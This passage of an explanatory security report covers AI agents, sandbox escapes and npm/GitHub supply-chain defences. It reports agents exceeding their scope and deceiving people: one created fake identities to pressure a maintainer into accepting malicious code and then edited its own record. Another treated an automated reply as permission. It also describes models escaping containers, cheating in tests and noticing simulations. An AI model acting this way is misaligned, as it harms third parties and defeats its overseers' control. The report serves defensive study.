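The true number of attempts must be higher, because the search covered only hidden text. It would have missed Khan's demonstration, which used a visible title. Still, the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found were much less effective than Khan's. When they replayed all 43 against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none after they removed the hidden comments. Cline's prompt was public, so Khan could test his text against it, as could anyone else.

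Nakibly and Babo also found that projects use hidden text to leave notes for their own agents, for example to claim a task or hand it over. These notes made up about two thirds of their 2,281 findings and became five times as common in their data over four months. In ten projects, 47 of the notes recorded that somebody had approved a change or bypassed a check. The notes are plain text in public threads, so anyone who can comment can forge one. If an agent accepts such a note as proof of approval, a stranger who is only allowed to comment can approve changes.

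## Tests of how often agents leave their sandbox or scope

Controlled tests show how often agents break out of a sandbox or exceed their task more reliably than incidents do, because people look most closely at the runs that went wrong. In some tests, researchers tell an agent to break out and measure whether it can. In others, they give it a task and count how often it oversteps the limits without being asked to.

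### Escaping from a container on instruction

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a test by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In each run, a model works in a container inside a virtual machine and must escape the container to read a flag stored in the virtual machine's own files. A model that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine, so the test puts nothing else at risk.

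The researchers weakened the container in 18 publicly known ways. Eight involve the software that runs containers, including bad settings such as giving a container full powers over its machine. Six involve the kernel, and four involve software such as Kubernetes that manages many containers. The researchers told the model that it had to escape but not which weakness to look for. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a security professional, from under ten minutes to about two hours.

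Each model had five attempts at each task, and many attempts cost only about a dollar. In the results from March 2026, the largest models usually succeeded at the two easiest levels, which mostly involve misconfigurations. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3 but never at levels 4 and 5, which include the hardest kernel flaws.

Those results were out of date within two months. The researchers tested newer models and let each run process 40 times as much text. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved every task at least once. The sandbox crashed during all 14 of its failed runs. The higher text limit explains part of the improvement, since the March results also improved steadily as models processed more text.

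A model may score low because it gives up rather than because it is incapable. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, but it gave up in 92% of the runs it failed. Claude Opus 4.5 never gave up before its budget ran out.

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench has a deliberate weakness, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would escape from a well-configured, up-to-date one. It also can't show how often an agent would try to escape without instructions. Although the researchers were specialists and had chosen each container's weakness themselves, they found four escape routes they had not planned. Two relied on a default password and a publicly known key that came with the virtual machine software, and two used a different kernel flaw from the intended one.

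### A network without planted weaknesses

AISI has since tested models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated company network for practising attacks) with no deliberate way in. AISI hardened the network with help from the security company SpecterOps. The models had to recover an administrator's password data from the network's research section. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

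AISI had given the models access to the network they attacked, so this was not a sandbox escape. The test is still relevant to sandboxes, because the package servers and build systems around a sandbox are also networked services that somebody has tried to secure. The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off the models' filters and one of Windows' main protections, and nobody was responding to alarms. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network.

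### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in July

These results don't show what agents do when nobody tells them to break in. On 21 July 2026, AISI published a study of cheating in its own security tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models sometimes took shortcuts or broke the rules. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Shortcuts inside a simulation harm nobody, but a week after publishing the study, AISI discovered agents that had gone much further.

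Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a capture-the-flag exercise 122 times, using seven models and two cyber ranges. It turned off the models' filters and gave the agents open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public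 who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The word "unsanctioned" suggests clearer limits than the agents were given. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI meant everything outside the simulated networks to be off limits. It had provided internet access so that agents could download tools, but did not tell them what they could and could not do with it. Some of the 19 actions may have broken no written rule, though this hardly excuses inventing people to deceive a stranger.

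The agents also had no need to escape their virtual machines, and AISI says that none of them tried to do so or to attack AISI's own systems. Simon Willison, a software developer, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing filters. His criticism of the setup is fair, but it does not explain why the models behaved differently. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44.

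The figure for Mythos 5 probably overstates how often it would do this from a fresh start, because its runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GitHub was a shared place to write for these agents, as Artifactory had been for OpenAI's. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

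### The September simulation

AISI then built a simulation that drew on earlier incidents. According to the Italian news report *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* (Punto Informatico), the sandbox had no internet access and the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts. In a complete attack, the model chose a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it and made harmless contributions to win trust. It then praised its own proposal from fake accounts until a reviewer accepted it.

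A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If each model had 48 runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages, Astra would have completed 14 attacks and Sol three. A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance, even with so few runs.

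The software that Astra attacked was outside the scope of its security test. When AISI gave stricter instructions stating that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified such attacks as harmless or not forbidden.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. An operator who sets up a reply like this for unattended agents has in effect approved whatever the agents propose.

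AISI thinks the main limitation is that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation. The measured rate could be too high or too low, because a model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody can be hurt, or behave better if it expects to be graded. Signs of a simulation are hard to hide. The unauthorised Cline release in February had installed an agent program called OpenClaw, and in April AISI described running the same program in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

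### OpenAI's lower figures

OpenAI's own tests rank Astra and Sol the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to get round controls or take excessive access in realistic browsing and workplace settings. Socket, a security company, criticises OpenAI for omitting the independent findings from its launch announcement, although the longer safety document published with the model describes them.

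Both sets of results can be right, because Astra may respect a clearly stated target in most work and still attack an outsider after a series of failures. OpenAI's workplace tests are probably the better guide for a company that gives Astra routine office tasks. AISI's simulation is more relevant to anyone who leaves Astra working for days on a problem it may not be able to solve.

The models that broke into Hugging Face ran without the standing instructions, filters against hacking and automatic reviews that accompany OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's preliminary findings, its production instructions and tooling cut the rate of infrastructure compromise to under 1% of the baseline.

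That would be a much larger effect than the nearly fivefold difference between Astra and Sol in AISI's simulation. But it is a company's early result about its own safeguards, and a relative figure. If agents compromised infrastructure in 10% of baseline runs, a hundredth of that would still be 0.1% of runs. In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, a reminder's effect faded within a few turns, so the part of the effect that comes from instructions may also weaken as a run goes on.

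### Why a low rate is not a boundary

Suppose each run has a 0.1% chance of ending in a compromise. An operator who starts 10,000 runs should expect 10 compromises. If the runs are independent, the chance of having none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, and at least one compromise becomes more likely than not after about 700 runs.

AI companies run agents on a larger scale than this. Anthropic's July review covered more than 140,000 runs. Only a tiny share ended in a break-in, but those runs still affected three organisations.

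It is also hard to prove that a rate is low. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent runs, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. The 44 clean runs in AISI's July exercise, taken together, therefore rule out only rates above about 7%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. An operator who wants no more than a 1% chance of a compromise in 10,000 runs needs a rate of about one in a million, and would need about three million clean runs to show it. Those runs would also have to resemble real use, including the impossible tasks and broken tools that preceded many of the incidents.

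The expected total of ten holds even if the runs are not independent, as long as the rate stays at 0.1%. Agents that can share what they find may raise the rate for later agents, as they probably did through OpenAI's message board and in AISI's July runs.

If a sandbox has no route to the internet, an agent cannot get there however many times it tries, so more runs do not increase the expected number of escapes. Real sandboxes have flaws, but once an operator closes a route, it stays closed for every later run. A better-behaved model still has a small chance of going wrong on each run.

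A low rate of escape attempts and a strong sandbox can multiply each other's effect. If agents try to escape in 0.1% of runs and the sandbox stops 99% of those attempts, the expected number of escapes in 10,000 runs falls from 10 to 0.1. This assumes that the sandbox fails at random. In practice, every run may share the same sandbox flaw, and an agent that tries once may keep trying until it finds that flaw.

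After its July incident, AISI concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It is giving its cyber ranges the finer network controls that its other tests already had. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

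## Stolen publishing rights, and how npm and GitHub now limit them

In most of the cases so far, an AI agent did something its operator had not intended. Since September 2025, people with stolen credentials have misused the same permissions, publishing rights on npm and write access on GitHub, far more widely than any agent has. GitHub, which owns npm, spent much of 2026 making it harder for one stolen credential to deliver malicious code to users, but several of its strongest limits apply only if a maintainer opts in.

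### How a package spreads itself

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. On npm, it travels inside a package and runs a script when someone installs that package. The script searches the machine for credentials. If it finds an npm publishing token, it releases new versions of the packages it can update with that token, each containing a copy of the worm. Other people install those versions because they already trust the packages, and the worm searches their machines too.

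The worm uses genuine tokens, so it doesn't need a flaw in npm. Build machines are especially useful to it. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* points out that they install long chains of dependencies and also hold publishing tokens, so the worm can spread between them without human involvement.

The first worm of this family, Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counted 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions. GitHub says in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it removed more than 500 packages, which may be a count of versions. It also stopped that version of the worm from spreading by blocking uploads that contained known traces of it.

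Later waves used the same idea. Mini Shai-Hulud compromised more than 170 packages in May 2026, and Miasma followed in June, according to SC Media. Miasma put malicious code into 32 packages from the software company Red Hat within 72 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*.

On 4 August somebody took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a widely used caching library. Within hours the worm had reached more than 1,280 packages with over two billion combined monthly installs. That install figure is the packages' normal traffic, not the number of machines that installed the worm.

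### The wfx-loot campaign

In November 2026 an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to steal more credentials. The security company Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot, after labels in the attacker's code. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* reports that 4,837 compromised accounts opened harmless-looking pull requests in 61,764 repositories, starting on 10 November. The attacker used these pull requests to test whether each stolen credential could change the repository.

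Where possible, the attacker added a script to the project's build instructions or npm installation step. The script collected the secrets available to the build job, including cloud credentials, and sent them out. The attacker then reversed the change, often within a minute, and deleted the record of the job. An owner who looked at the repository afterwards might have seen only a missing number in the list of past jobs.

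The confirmed thefts are a small part of the total. In early reports, Aikido counted 1,806 repositories where the script ran, and Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later gave about 1,970 cases. SafeDep, another security company, found malicious changes in 8,093 repositories, according to iXBT's Russian-language report *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). SafeDep checked only the main branches of public projects, so the true number is probably higher.

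About one probe in six went to a repository that the compromised account did not own but could write to as a collaborator or organisation member. The security company StepSecurity traced some of the stolen tokens to an app that connects GitHub to the hosting company Fly.io. GitHub had issued these tokens so that the app could act on its users' behalf, and anyone who held one could do the same.

Many victims had apparently not cleaned up after an earlier attack. Accounts hit by a campaign called GhostAction in October were about 1,000 times more likely than others to be involved in wfx-loot. In more than 100 repositories, the new attacker put the script into files that GhostAction had left behind. Aikido thinks different people ran the two campaigns, so the owners most likely had not replaced their credentials or removed the malicious files.

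Replacing credentials might not have been enough after wfx-loot either. Where the script reached a cloud account, it could change the rules for who had access. In Amazon's cloud, it rewrote a role (a set of permissions that a program can take on) so that any Amazon cloud account could use it. That change stays in force even after the owner replaces every password and token, so the owner also has to find what the intruder changed, as with the signing key at OpenAI.

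### Where agents come in

AI agents add to the danger because they install many packages. Bloom Security, a company that monitors such installations, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing the package or its maintainer. The figures exclude dependencies. They come from a few dozen organisations, so they may not hold elsewhere.

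The machines that run agents also hold credentials worth stealing. The wfx-loot script searched for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot tokens as well as the usual cloud and registry credentials. A malicious package that an agent installs can search for the same credentials.

Agents have also given attackers a new place to put code. Some coding tools read a settings file from the repository they open, and that file can make them start a program. During the June attack on Red Hat, the attacker added such files to several branches, so that opening one in Claude Code or the editor VS Code would run malware. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) notes that removing the malicious packages from npm leaves these files in place. If a tool follows them, anyone who can write to the repository can start programs as if they were the user.

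### Trusted publishing, step by step

The main defence against stolen publishing tokens is to stop storing them. Trusted publishing, which npm has offered since July 2025, replaces a stored token with a check on which build job is asking to publish. npm's *Trusted publishers* and Optimism's *Stop rotating npm tokens delete them*, an account by a software team that adopted the system, describe how it works:

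1. On npm, the maintainer names the repository and the workflow that may publish the package. A workflow is a file of build instructions. The maintainer can also require a GitHub "environment", a named set of rules that can demand approval or allow only certain branches.
2. When the workflow runs, the build service gives the job a signed identity token. The token states which repository and workflow the job belongs to.
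3. The job presents this token to npm, which checks the signature and compares the details with the maintainer's entry.
4. If they match, npm issues a publishing token that covers only that package and expires within minutes. The job publishes the new version and discards the token.

Trusted publishing stops anyone who copies a token from a laptop, log or configuration file and tries to use it later, as somebody did with Cline. But npm still accepts older kinds of token unless the maintainer turns them off for the package. If a project adopts trusted publishing but leaves an old token working, anyone who steals that token can still use it to publish.

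GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that new npm tokens with write access would last seven days by default and 90 at most, where previously they could last forever. npm revoked its older "classic" tokens in December. According to The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026), maintainers could still create 90-day tokens that publish without a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. A 90-day limit does little to stop a worm that publishes within minutes of finding a token.

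### Thefts that trusted publishing does not stop

npm's documentation says the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". That is too strong, as the theft of TanStack's token from a running build job showed.

An attacker with write access to the repository may not need to steal a token, because they can often change the workflow and let it publish. In the Red Hat case, the attacker used a maintainer's GitHub account to create temporary branches, some of which existed for about a second. Each contained a fake workflow with the same filename as the real one. npm compared the filename but not the branch, and accepted the releases.

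Red Hat required review for changes to its main branch. That protection worked, but the attacker did not need the main branch. BoostSecurity infers that the packages did not require a GitHub environment, since an environment rule limiting releases to the protected branch would have blocked the attack. Adnan Khan, who found the flaw in Cline, told the company that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs are personal access tokens, which let a program act as a GitHub user. Khan's comment slightly understates the benefit of trusted publishing, because an attacker now has to start a build on GitHub, where the maintainers and others can see it.

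An environment tied to the main branch would not have stopped someone who could already push to that branch. In September an attacker with that access released a malicious version of dforge-mcp, a program that gives AI agents additional tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* says the attacker changed the release workflow to let it publish unattended. The malicious version remained the latest for about 35 minutes.

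A carelessly written workflow can give a stranger the same power. On 28 August somebody released ten malicious versions of a package with 671,000 monthly downloads without stealing any npm credential. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, the project's release workflow started when anyone wrote a certain comment on a pull request, and it ran the code proposed there. The workflow could also request an identity token, and npm correctly identified the job even though the project had let strangers control it.

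### The repository-name flaw

In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in the identification step. npm had recognised repositories by name, although GitHub names can pass to new owners. If a maintainer renamed a repository, moved it to another account or deleted it, and forgot that npm still trusted the old name, anyone who then registered that name on GitHub could publish the package.

Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Bloom tested the attack on its own package and repositories. It does not know whether anyone else had used the flaw.

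npm could have prevented this by checking the permanent numbers that GitHub gives every repository and owner. These numbers stay the same when a name changes, and GitHub's identity tokens already included both. In April, GitHub (2026) had already announced that it was adding them to the part of the token that cloud providers usually check, because a new owner of an old name could otherwise gain access to the previous owner's cloud resources. The change was automatic only for repositories created, renamed or transferred after 18 June.

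Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted publishing entry now expires unless it is used for a first release within two days. That release ties the entry to the repository's permanent identity, so someone who later takes over the repository's name cannot use it. A maintainer who prepares the entry a week before a release has to delete it and start again, which is a minor annoyance.

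GitHub has not said whether the fix also protects entries that were used to publish before it. Maintainers should check that they still control every repository listed for their packages, and recreate entries that point to an old name. Bloom says the same weakness affects npm packages published from GitLab.

### What a provenance attestation proves

A release made through the repository-name flaw would have carried a valid provenance attestation. npm creates one automatically when a public package comes from a public repository through trusted publishing on GitHub or GitLab. The attestation records the package's repository, branch, exact source version and workflow, and a signature protects it from later changes.

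The information in a provenance attestation can be true even when the package is malicious. The keyv, Red Hat and dforge-mcp releases had valid attestations because they came from those projects' repositories. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated dforge-mcp, wrote that "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest".

An attestation is still useful if users compare it with what they expect. The Red Hat attestations recorded the temporary branches, so a check that releases came from the main branch would have exposed the malicious ones. The keyv and dforge-mcp releases would have passed the same check because their malicious code was on the main branch.

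To detect an attack that uses the repository-name flaw, a user could compare the name in the attestation with the project's current home. Comparing it with the previous release might not help, because the attacker would have taken over the name that release came from. A permanent repository number would distinguish the attacker's repository from the original.

A missing attestation is also a useful warning. @IT's *「もう開発者はシークレットを使うな」 GitHubが「今日できる」4つのセキュリティ対策を紹介* (2026) describes GitHub's advice to investigate when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, since someone may have published it with a stolen token. Attestations can also be missing for innocent reasons, because npm does not create them for packages built on the build service CircleCI or from private repositories.

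### GitHub's changes in 2026

GitHub summarised most of its changes in July and linked each to a stage of the attacks it had seen. In September it changed the default for new trusted publishers (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026) and added a control on the build cache (Gooding, *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, 2026). The table also includes October's fix for the repository-name flaw.

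| Change | Attack step it removes | Cost to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Staged publishing on npm (May; default for new trusted publishers since September) | A build job releases a malicious version without a person's approval | Somebody must approve each release with a second login factor |
| Important npm accounts become read-only for 72 hours after an email change or use of a recovery code (June) | An intruder takes over an account and publishes immediately | The real owner also has to wait |
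| npm version 12 blocks installation scripts, and packages from outside the registry, by default (announced in June) | Malware runs as soon as somebody installs a package | Builds that need these features fail until somebody allows them |
| Trusted publishers must make a first release within two days, which ties them to a permanent repository identity (October) | A stranger registers an abandoned repository name and publishes | Unused entries expire, and maintainers must recreate them |
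| Jobs started by less trusted events can read the shared build cache but not write to it (June); further cache limits through "cache-mode" (September) | A minor job plants code for a release job to run | Some test jobs may run more slowly, and maintainers must set the further limits |
| GitHub's standard download step refuses strangers' code in commonly abused kinds of job (June) | A pull request runs code in a job that holds secrets | Projects that rely on this must review the risk and opt out |
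| Administrators can limit who and what may start workflows (June) | An outsider starts a job with powerful permissions | Somebody must write the rules and handle exceptions |
| GitHub holds suspicious jobs in public repositories for approval (July) | A stolen GitHub token starts a job that collects secrets | A collaborator must review jobs that GitHub holds by mistake |
| Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater, waits three days before proposing a routine update (July) | A new malicious version spreads before anyone detects it | Ordinary improvements arrive later; security fixes do not wait |

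Of these, staged publishing most limits what an attacker can do with a stolen publishing right. The build job's credentials only let it upload a version to a waiting area, and a maintainer has to approve that version before anyone can install it. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the Red Hat attack, and it would probably have stopped the other attacks that relied on an automatic release.

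Approval works best against releases the maintainer isn't expecting. If an attacker slips code into an expected release, the maintainer may approve it without noticing. npm now scans the package for malware before it enables the approval button, but this helps only if the scanner recognises the code. A person can also approve a release from a compromised machine or enter a login code on a fake website. The Hacker News notes that the 2025 attack on the popular package chalk began with this kind of phishing.

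Maintainers need a recent version of npm, a small change to their release workflow, and someone available to approve each release. Approving every release will be tiresome for anyone who publishes a test version every night. npm now allows up to ten trusted publishers per package, so a project could let one workflow publish directly and another only submit versions for approval. But npm accepts a release that matches any one of these entries, so a release can skip approval if it matches a less strict entry.

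In August, InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) noted that the moderate changes took effect automatically, while staged and trusted publishing remained optional. The September change partly addresses this criticism because new trusted publishers can only submit versions for approval unless the maintainer allows direct publishing. Existing trusted publishers keep their old permissions, and the new default does not protect packages whose maintainers have not adopted trusted publishing.

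The OpenJS Foundation's older guide, *Publishing securely on npm*, did not yet recommend trusted publishing for high-value packages, partly because maintainers had to configure each package by hand and could not fully enforce a second login factor. In February 2026, GitHub removed the need for manual configuration of each package by letting maintainers configure many at once (*npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*). Staged publishing largely deals with the second-factor problem.

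### Delays, scripts and stolen GitHub accounts

Developers argued most about the waiting periods. Some quoted by InfoQ thought 72 hours was too short to protect a maintainer who was ill or travelling. Another said he had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. Control of the domain would have let him reset the author's password and send code to roughly 70,000 companies. An author who no longer reads that address might not notice even if the wait were 30 days.

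Many critics wanted authors to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have long done. A hijacked build job could not easily fake a signature made outside the build system. One reply was that Linux distributions are safer mainly because few people can publish and updates arrive after a delay. Signing also depends on volunteers protecting their keys, whereas a delay works even if they do nothing.

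Dependabot's three-day delay looks well chosen for the attacks described here, most of which researchers noticed within hours. But it doesn't cover an agent that runs an install command itself. To give agents the same protection, an operator has to delay their downloads too, for example at the package proxy.

Blocking installation scripts removes the step that made the worms spread so fast, but it leaves the malicious code in the package. The code in dforge-mcp didn't need an installation script because it ran when somebody started the program. An agent usually installs a package to use it, often within seconds, so the change protects an agent's sandbox less than it protects a machine that only downloads the package.

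Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that attackers planted secret-stealing workflows on more than 13,500 branches from September onwards. The security company Wiz examined runs in public repositories and found that GitHub's hold on suspicious jobs had stopped all of them. The hold does not cover private repositories, where Wiz saw the malicious jobs finish.

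But in November the wfx-loot script ran in more than 1,800 public repositories despite the same control. The difference may be that Gheist added new workflows on new branches, while wfx-loot mostly edited workflows that projects already used, and such edits are harder to tell from ordinary work. GitHub's restrictions on outsiders would not have helped, because the attacker had trusted contributors' credentials. A firewall for build jobs might have blocked the outgoing stolen data, but GitHub's version was still a preview in July and only recorded connections.

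### PyPI's version of the same limits

PyPI also offers trusted publishing, which BoostSecurity says follows the same model. The maintainer names an organisation, a repository, a workflow filename and, optionally, an environment, but cannot name a branch. A Python project that leaves out the environment may therefore be open to the method used against Red Hat. Requiring an environment that accepts only a protected branch blocks that method, but it takes some set-up and, if the project also requires approval, adds a wait to each release.

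GitHub's changes to build caches and workflow triggers protect Python projects that build on GitHub Actions as much as JavaScript ones. npm's staged publishing and its new rules on installation scripts apply only to npm packages. Trusted publishing on either registry protects packages that already have an owner, but it does not stop someone from opening an account and publishing under an unused name, as Claude did during its test.

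Projects with one maintainer are the hardest to protect on either registry, because nobody else reviews changes and whoever steals the maintainer's GitHub credentials can usually reach the main branch. BoostSecurity still recommends forcing releases through a protected branch, because this makes an attack slower and more visible than publishing from a branch that exists for a second.

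## Sandboxes for coding agents on developers' machines and in the cloud

GitHub's and npm's new limits mostly deal with credentials that have already been stolen. Whether an agent, or a package it installs, can take a credential depends on the machine where the agent runs. On a developer's laptop, a coding agent without a sandbox has the developer's permissions, so it can read saved tokens and change any project the developer can.

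Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, have sandboxes that restrict the commands the agent runs. The container company Docker offers Docker Sandboxes, which puts the whole agent (Claude Code or Codex, for example) inside a virtual machine. The three products' defaults differ a good deal, according to Anthropic, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Docker's *Isolation layers*. The Codex column describes the version on a developer's machine as of May 2026.

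| | Claude Code | Codex | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | Only if the user turns it on | Yes | Yes, the agent starts inside it |
| What it encloses | Shell commands and the programs they start | Commands and the programs they start | The whole agent, in a virtual machine |
| What commands can change | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders | Anything in the virtual machine, and the shared project folder |
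| What commands can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer | The virtual machine and the shared project folder |
| Network | No destinations until somebody approves them | Off | A list of allowed destinations, some of them broad |

Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if a component the sandbox needs is missing, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. A setting prevents it from starting in that case.

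### Limits on files and processes

Claude Code and Codex both rely on the operating system to enforce their limits. On a Mac they use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in system for restricting programs, and on Linux they use bubblewrap, which controls which parts of the computer a program can see and change. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex first presents the whole disk as read-only and then makes the project folder writable. Codex also gives the commands it runs a separate list of processes, so they cannot see programs outside the sandbox. Another Linux feature, seccomp, can filter a program's requests to the kernel, such as those to open a network connection.

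The limits also apply to every program a command starts. They stop a malicious package from changing the user's login scripts or replacing a program the user will run later.

These sandboxes do much less to protect secrets. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read files that hold credentials, and Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to block. Users have to list the files themselves or turn on a setting that hides their home directory. If they do neither, an installation script can read a saved npm token, and only the network limits stop it from sending the token elsewhere.

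Claude Code's sandbox also doesn't cover all of Claude Code. The agent's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers (helper programs that give an agent extra tools) have the user's full access. To put all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic suggests running the entire Claude Code program in a container or in Anthropic's separate sandboxing tool.

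Some ordinary commands fail inside the sandbox, and Claude may retry them outside it. The user normally has to approve the retry, but a rule that already approves the command also approves the retry. Someone who wrote such a rule to save a few clicks may not realise that it lets the command run without the sandbox's limits. Users and administrators can turn these retries off.

### Why a configuration file is permission to run code later

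NVIDIA's AI security testers consider three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- Block network connections except to known-good destinations, so that an intruder cannot easily send out data or control the machine from elsewhere.
- Block writes outside the workspace, the folder the agent is working on.
- Block writes to configuration files everywhere, including inside the workspace.

The third control is needed because many configuration files name a command that another program will run. Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code, runs scripts called Git hooks when a developer saves a change. Code editors can start tasks when somebody opens a project, as in the June attack on Red Hat. If an agent writes to one of these files, the next time the developer uses the tool, it runs the agent's command outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions. Build caches are dangerous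 for the same reason.

The company Pillar Security counts what programs outside the sandbox do with an agent's files as part of the sandbox boundary. vuln.today's *Claude Code CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let a settings file written inside the sandbox cause commands to run outside it. The flaw received the highest possible severity score, 10.

Claude Code now blocks sandboxed commands from changing its own settings, Git hooks, editor settings and shell startup files. Users can't exempt a single path from this protection. Codex makes the project's Git folder and its own settings folders read-only. NVIDIA wants a stricter rule: users could change these files by hand but could not approve changes by the agent. Claude Code does not quite meet this rule because a user can still approve a retry outside the sandbox.

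A repository can also include its own Claude Code settings, which can exclude named commands from the sandbox unless someone has locked it through administrator settings or when starting the program. The excluded commands still go through the usual approval rules, but a developer who opens an unfamiliar project might not know that its author excluded them from the sandbox.

No list of protected files can cover everything that runs later, because the agent's job is to write code. To repair a program, an agent may have to edit the program's build instructions, which run the next time somebody builds it. Instructions for GitHub Actions are often in the same folder and run when the developer uploads the project. An agent with no access to the build system can therefore still write code that the build system will later run.

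By default, Docker Sandboxes shares the project folder directly, so the agent's changes appear on the developer's machine immediately. Docker advises users to treat the changed files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and review them before building, committing or opening the project in an editor. Users need to check Git hooks separately because Git's usual list of changes does not include them.

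Docker also offers a "clone mode", in which the agent can only read the original repository and works on a private copy inside the virtual machine. The agent's changes don't reach the developer's files until the developer fetches them. This is much better for an unattended agent, though the developer still has to review the code before running it. The agent can also still read everything in the original folder, including password files that Git is set to ignore.

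### Containers and virtual machines

A container shares its machine's kernel. It hides the rest of the machine from the agent as long as the container is properly configured and the kernel has no flaw the agent can exploit. In SandboxEscapeBench, the strongest models escaped from containers with known configuration or kernel weaknesses.

Agents that build software often need to start containers, so developers may be tempted to connect the agent to the Docker service on their own machine. Anthropic warns that this effectively gives the agent access to the whole machine, because the service is another confused deputy that carries out the agent's requests with much greater permissions than the agent has.

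Docker Sandboxes gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel and a private Docker service. The agent has administrator rights there, so it can install any software. Docker relies on the virtual machine's boundary to contain the agent, rather than on permissions inside it. OpenAI's rebuilt research environment uses the same kind of boundary to protect against kernel flaws.

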